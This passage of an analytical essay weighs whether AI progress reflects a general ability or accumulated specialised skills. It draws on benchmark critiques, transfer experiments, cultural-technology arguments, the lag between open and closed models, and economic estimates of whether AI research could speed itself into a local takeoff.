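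Kearns warns against applying the layered model to machines, because it describes how abilities vary among people. Ilić and Gignac tried to group benchmarks by human abilities and failed, which is some evidence for that worry. Still, a checklist doesn't need the ten abilities to form ten statistical factors in machines. A driving examiner can test parking and reversing separately even if every learner who can do one can do the other. The more important limitation, raised by Goldfeder and colleagues, is that a definition based on human abilities leaves out useful things people can't do.

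### Generality without intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want researchers to stop asking how intelligent a model is. They separate three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI:

- Generality: a good system should do well across many tasks.
- Stability: a fixed set of tasks will remain a fair sample of what matters.
- Realism: some inner property called intelligence produces the scores.

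They argue that evaluation needs only the first. In their example, three engineers each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first engineer aims for a good average across all three sports. The second assumes handball and badminton are enough, and her robot fails at polo. The third tries to build in "athletic intelligence", but no such property can meet the conflicting demands of the three sports.

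The second robot is a fair warning about fixed benchmarks. The third proves less, because Dhar and colleagues stipulate that the sports' demands conflict too much for any common property to satisfy them. If speed and balance helped in all three, the third engineer would do well. The argument still needs to show that mental tasks conflict in the way the sports are assumed to.

They first define generality as average performance over an environment of tasks, weighted by how likely each task is. But they note that two systems can have the same average even if one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. So they borrow an idea from Hernández-Orallo and arrange tasks by difficulty. A general system should succeed at nearly everything up to some level and then fail, whereas a specialist succeeds at some easy tasks and some hard ones. Their final measure of generality is 1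 divided by the spread of a system's successes over the levels of difficulty.

That idea is sensible, but the formula for it doesn't work as written. Suppose one system solves every task up to difficulty 6 and nothing harder, and another solves every task up to difficulty 12. Both drop cleanly from success to failure, as a general system should. The second system's successes cover a wider range of difficulty, so its spread is larger, and the formula gives it a generality of 0.08, against 0.24 for the first. The formula would therefore lower a system's generality score if it learned to solve harder tasks while still solving all the easier ones.

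Even with a better formula, researchers would have to decide which tasks to include in the environment and how to compare the difficulty of a poem with that of a proof. A company that only wants to choose a model could make those decisions to suit its own work and ignore realism, because it doesn't need to know why the model does well. Someone forecasting a local takeoff does need to know why, because the same scores could come from a single learning method or from thousands of separate fixes, and only a model with a single method could improve at everything after one discovery.

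## Which view does the growth of AI ability support?

Scores alone can't show what lies behind an AI model's abilities, but how it acquired them might. Hanson and people who believe in a general ability should have different expectations about how AI has improved. Neither side wrote down its predictions in this form, but they follow fairly directly from each side's arguments.

| | If Hanson is right | If there is a general ability |
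|---|---|---|
| What makes one system better than another | More and better content | A better way of learning or thinking |
| How new skills arrive | Piece by piece, each with its own work | Many unrelated skills improve together |
| What practice on one task does | Helps with tasks that share its parts | Helps with tasks nobody practised |
| How long a leader stays ahead | Briefly, because advances spread | Perhaps for good, once its AI improves itself |

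The last row is partly independent of the others, because a general method can leak to every competitor within a year and a company might keep a thousand narrow tools secret.

### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton looked back over seventy years of AI research. He argued that researchers kept building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helped for a while, but that programs using general methods and much more computing power then overtook them. These methods were learning and search, which means trying out many possibilities.

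Speech recognition is one of Sutton's examples. In the 1970s, some teams wrote programs that contained knowledge about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical programs that had less of this knowledge but did far more calculation. Sutton saw the same pattern in chess, Go and recognising objects in pictures.

This history counts against Lenat's Cyc, the store of hand-entered facts that Hanson admired. Language models now hold far more everyday knowledge than Cyc, without anyone having entered it fact by fact. But Sutton's examples also relied partly on human knowledge. Deep Blue won at chess mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, but its chips also checked each position for about 8,000 features, many of them chosen by people.

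The lesson is also a problem for Yudkowsky, who expected progress to come from about ten deep insights. Sutton gives much of the credit to computing power, which any project with enough money can buy. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* compares the current investment in AI to the Manhattan Project, which people had doubted because it seemed too expensive, and says that progress would be slower without this investment. Because this route takes so much money, a small team in a basement could not follow it unnoticed.

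### One method, many skills

In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. The same learning method produced world-class play in all three games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the network that played chess couldn't play Go. So a general learning method can produce systems that are each limited to one task.

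The transformer is a kind of neural network in which each part of the input can draw on every other part. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 to improve machine translation, and within a few years others had used it to write text and computer programs, transcribe speech and recognise pictures. The version of AlphaFold that solved most protein shapes relied on a related design. A single network can also do many of these jobs, so a trained network can be general as well as the method used to build it.

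The switch to transformers from an older kind of network helped with translation, speech and proteins, as the general-ability view predicts. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that this switch explained most of the efficiency gains they could account for between 2012 and 2023, and that its benefit grew with model size. The switch made a huge difference, though Hanson had written that he never saw a choice between reasonable architectures do so.

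Inventing the transformer did not give Google control of AI. Google published the design, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. This supports Hanson's claim that information spreads between competitors, though he was wrong to doubt that an architecture could matter so much.

Later progress also seems to fit his view better. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better methods reduced the computing needed to match the language model GPT-2 by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 per year. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch to transformers can't explain this. Cunningham and colleagues describe the pace of improvement in AI methods as smooth and steady, which many small improvements would produce more easily than a few big ideas, though those seven years may have included some big ideas too.

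### Does practice on one task help with others?

Companies now improve language models partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a maths problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to right answers more likely. If this training strengthens a general ability, a model that practises only maths should get better at other things.

In 2025 Tianzhe Chu and colleagues tested models on a slightly changed version of a task they had practised. The models had to combine four playing cards to make 24, with jacks, queens and kings all counting as 10. In the changed version, these cards counted as 11, 12 and 13. Reinforcement learning under the old rule raised the score under the new one from 11.5% to 15%. Training the model to imitate worked examples instead lowered the score from 11.5% to 3.4%, probably because the model had memorised the old values.

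Maggie Huan and colleagues tried a bigger step in the same year by training copies of one model on maths alone. The copies trained with reinforcement learning also improved in other fields, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse in them. However, the team also examined more than twenty models that other groups had trained to reason, and found that most of the gains in maths had not carried over to other fields.

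A third experiment may explain why the results vary. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues gave a model practice in six fields and found that it improved at maths, programming and science even when it practised something else. It hardly improved at logic puzzles, simulations and questions about tables unless it practised them. Maths, programming and science are also common in the text that language models learn from before this practice starts. Reinforcement learning may therefore draw out skills that the model already picked up from people's writing.

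This is more transfer than psychologists have found in adults who do brain training, and it supports the general-ability view. But Hanson could also explain much of it. A habit of checking each step of a calculation is a tool, though an unusually widely useful one, and Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected it to help with any task that has steps to check. Hanson can't easily explain a model that gains equally on tasks with nothing in common, but none of the three experiments found that.

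AI companies also behave as though transfer between skills were limited. They buy specialised data from suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI, and they build practice environments, such as a copy of an online shop in which a program can check whether the model refunded the right customer. They would have little reason to pay for these if practice at maths were enough. But even a very general learner needs lessons, so this spending doesn't show that the models lack general ability.

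Uneven ability is the other main evidence for accumulated skills. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to improve a piece of code or a training method, but usually fail at complex debugging. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes a real café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork, and counts such complex tasks among the models' main weaknesses.

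AI's uneven abilities fit both views. A system that is excellent at speeding up code and poor at running a café may have many separate skills rather than one strong general ability. But a single general learner would also become uneven if it got better feedback on some tasks than on others. A program can easily time a piece of code, and can do so a million times, whereas it may take a year to find out that a café manager offended a supplier.

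Gaps can also close quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* says that scores on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. It would help to know whether the companies had trained their models on similar tasks.

### Learning from what people wrote

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before they practise anything. This suggests that Henrich's account of human success, in which people get most of their competence from others, might also apply to machines.

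*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025) argues that large models are like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use what others know. It was written by the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the sociologist James Evans and Cosma Shalizi, the statistician who wrote about Thomson's model. A price, for example, compresses many facts about supply and demand into one number, which a buyer can act on without knowing those facts. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers who rated the model's answers.

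Farrell and colleagues also deny that these models are becoming intelligent agents. People and other animals act on a changing world, build new theories of it and revise them when they turn out to be wrong. They argue that large models only summarise and rearrange what such agents have produced, and that making the models bigger won't change this. On his own site, Shalizi (2025) calls the models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

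The first half of this is persuasive, but the second half doesn't follow from it. A scholar brought up in a library also got nearly everything she knows from other people, and she can still have new ideas. To show that a model can't, Farrell and colleagues would need evidence of how models handle unfamiliar problems. They argue that models are likely to fail at these because they learn to reproduce typical text, and so should be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in new ones. Farrell and Shalizi repeated this argument in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, adding that a model may give no sign that a situation is unfamiliar.

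That is a fair warning about rare cases, but as a limit on what models can do, it looks weaker than it did in March 2025. GPT-6 Astra has since done very well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, though it may have been trained on similar ones. By August 2025, Farrell had granted, in a post reprinted in *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), that models had improved on various measures. He added that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was talking less about AGI, but that is evidence about Altman rather than about AI ability.

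Henrich is more open to the idea that AI will add to culture. In *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in 2025 what would happen if billions of AIs could copy one another's skills perfectly and all talk to one another at once. Patel suggested that people would be like the isolated Tasmanians by comparison. Henrich agreed that AI had great potential to enlarge what he calls the collective brain, the network of people who learn from one another. But he said he had no strong opinions, and he expected that at some point AI would still be a tool, because people are the ones who care about things and want to invent them.

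His worries follow from his theory. A huge number of inventions began as copying mistakes, so a population of perfect copies would lose a source of new ideas. To show that chance meetings also matter, he cited a study which found that Silicon Valley companies refer to each other's patents more often when their employees use the same coffee shops. Wars, epidemics and bad weather also force people to try something different, and identical AIs might not get enough of these shocks.

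Patel replied that language models make plenty of mistakes, and that the way they invent false facts is not so different from creativity. Henrich thought there might be a way to use this.

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind presented a few weeks after their conversation appeared, shows one way. A language model proposes changes to a program, another program scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. The system found a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that follows from the mathematician Volker Strassen's 1969 work. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer for about three-quarters and improved on it for about a fifth.

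Sahin, writing for an institute at the Technical University of Munich, asks whether language models will add anything important to human culture or only repeat it. AlphaEvolve offers an early answer. It did add something, and the way it did so fits both views. One general model proposed the changes for problems in several branches of mathematics, as believers in a general ability would expect. But the proposals were mostly small variations on earlier ones, and the system kept whatever scored well, as the canoe builders did. It works only on problems where a program can score the proposals.

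In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) take the cultural account furthest. They call language models "the cultural ratchet made computationally active" and expect the next big gains to come from societies of people and AIs, with intelligence growing like a city, a comparison Hanson had used in 2010. They also deny that intelligence is a single quantity, but one common factor explains much of the difference between AI models' scores.

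Their most interesting evidence comes from single models. In an earlier study, Evans and others found that the reasoning text of models such as DeepSeek-R1 often reads like a debate, with one voice proposing an answer and another objecting. When researchers rewarded models only for correct answers, this kind of text became more common, and encouraging it made the models more accurate. Evans and colleagues conclude that good reasoning is social even within one mind. That may be right, but the models were trained on a vast number of human arguments, so it isn't surprising that they produce debates when doing so improves their answers. A general ability might also consist of habits like this, which improve answers to many hard problems.

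Evans co-wrote the *Science* article, which said that large models are not agents. A year later he described agents that copy themselves, share out a task and combine the results. The two positions are consistent if the intelligence belongs to the group rather than to any member. Legg and Hutter allow for both groups and single minds. *From AGI to ASI*, which they wrote with Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026), lists four routes from human-level AI to something far beyond it: bigger models, new kinds of model, large collectives of agents, and AI that improves itself.

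### Hanson on language models

In 2023, soon after ChatGPT made language models famous, Hanson told Hanania that he still put the chance of a fast takeoff that ends the world below 1%. He said that nearly all useful computer systems were specialised tools rather than "general agents with sort of general goals".

This no longer describes what people use. A single language model now writes programs, translates letters, answers medical questions and carries out long tasks with other software. These abilities count against his expectation that useful systems would stay narrow. His remark about goals holds up better, since a chatbot that can do a hundred jobs need not have a plan for the whole future.

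Hanson has since moved much of his attention elsewhere. Of the twelve posts he published between mid-September and late October 2026, only "Don't Other AIs" has AI in its title. It returns to his older complaint that people who fear AI see it as an alien tribe, when they could see it as a descendant. He may be right about the feeling, but this doesn't bear on whether one project could pull ahead. Most of the other posts concern what he calls cultural drift, in which societies change their customs without finding out whether the changes help them. He now worries about this failure in the process he credits with making humans successful.

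### How long does a leader stay ahead?

Google had the best official score on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, Anthropic in July and OpenAI in September. Hanson would expect the lead to change this often, though one test is a narrow basis for judging an industry.

A better measure is how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained connection strengths, so anyone can download, run and change the model, while the developer of a closed model keeps them private. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points.

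The lag varies between skills, and was about seven months on the IKEA test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two, in which case four months would be nearer eight. It also warns that its private tests may exaggerate the lag, because outside companies that run the open models sometimes run them badly. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges models by paid work and finds that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and other tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

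The lag, whether four months or eight, is very short compared with the decades for which the Enigma codebreakers kept their methods secret. This is the best evidence for Hanson in the record of AI since 2008, but it has two weaknesses.

Open models may keep up partly because their developers can train them on the answers of closed ones, a practice called distillation. This works only if the leading company sells access to its model. Epoch compares released models, so it can't show how far ahead a company might get with a model it kept for its own researchers.

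The other weakness is that a lag in months doesn't show how far ahead the leader is unless we know how fast AI is improving. If research sped up tenfold and copying still took four months, the leader would be ahead by more than three years of progress at the present pace. Hanson's view requires copying to speed up along with research. It might, since the copiers would have AI too, but no one has seen it happen. Yudkowsky's scenario begins when AI takes over its own improvement, so a short lag before that point fits both views.

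### Does AI research speed itself up?

AI already helps build AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this help is enough to make progress accelerate without more researchers or computers. They model a loop in which better methods produce more capable AI, which helps researchers find better methods.

They estimate that making the methods 1% more efficient raises a model's ability by 0.065 points on Epoch's index, and that 1% more research effort eventually makes the methods 1% more efficient. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point of ability must therefore raise research productivity by about 15%, because 0.065 × 15 is about 1. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents arrived.

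At 9%, a 1% improvement in methods leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.35%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. The loop more than doubles the effect of each improvement, but the gains shrink toward zero. At 15%, each round would produce as large a gain as the one before.

Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and several of its numbers are close to guesses. They also think the 9% has been rising, so they don't rule out that the loop will soon sustain itself. For now, their result favours Hanson, who doubted that such a loop would run away.

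They describe two ways the loop could pass the threshold without producing a takeoff. One is that AI may speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two steps that cost £50 million each, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total falls from £100 million to £50.5 million, and further improvements to that step can save at most another £0.5 million. Growth would spurt, then stop when the other step becomes the bottleneck.

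AI may instead become very good at improving AI methods without getting much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" abilities, which help with AI research, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The loop can continue even if only the narrow abilities improve. Whether the broad ones also improve depends on transfer, and the reinforcement learning experiments suggest that they would improve unevenly.

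Faster progress alone wouldn't prove that a general ability was improving itself. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more work than the last, if more contributors join and shared results save them from repeating one another's work. Writing and printing sped up progress this way long before computers. Such an acceleration would come from cumulative culture and would advance the whole field.

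A local takeoff can happen only if the gains stay with one project. Epoch's 8-point gap gives a rough idea of what a leader might gain by keeping its best model to itself. If each point makes research 9% more productive, an 8-point lead would make a project's researchers about twice as productive as those of a rival using the best open model. At 15% a point, they would be three times as productive. So far the leaders have sold access to most of their best models, so their rivals can rent much of the advantage. But a company that expected its AI to improve itself might gain more by keeping it private than by selling it.
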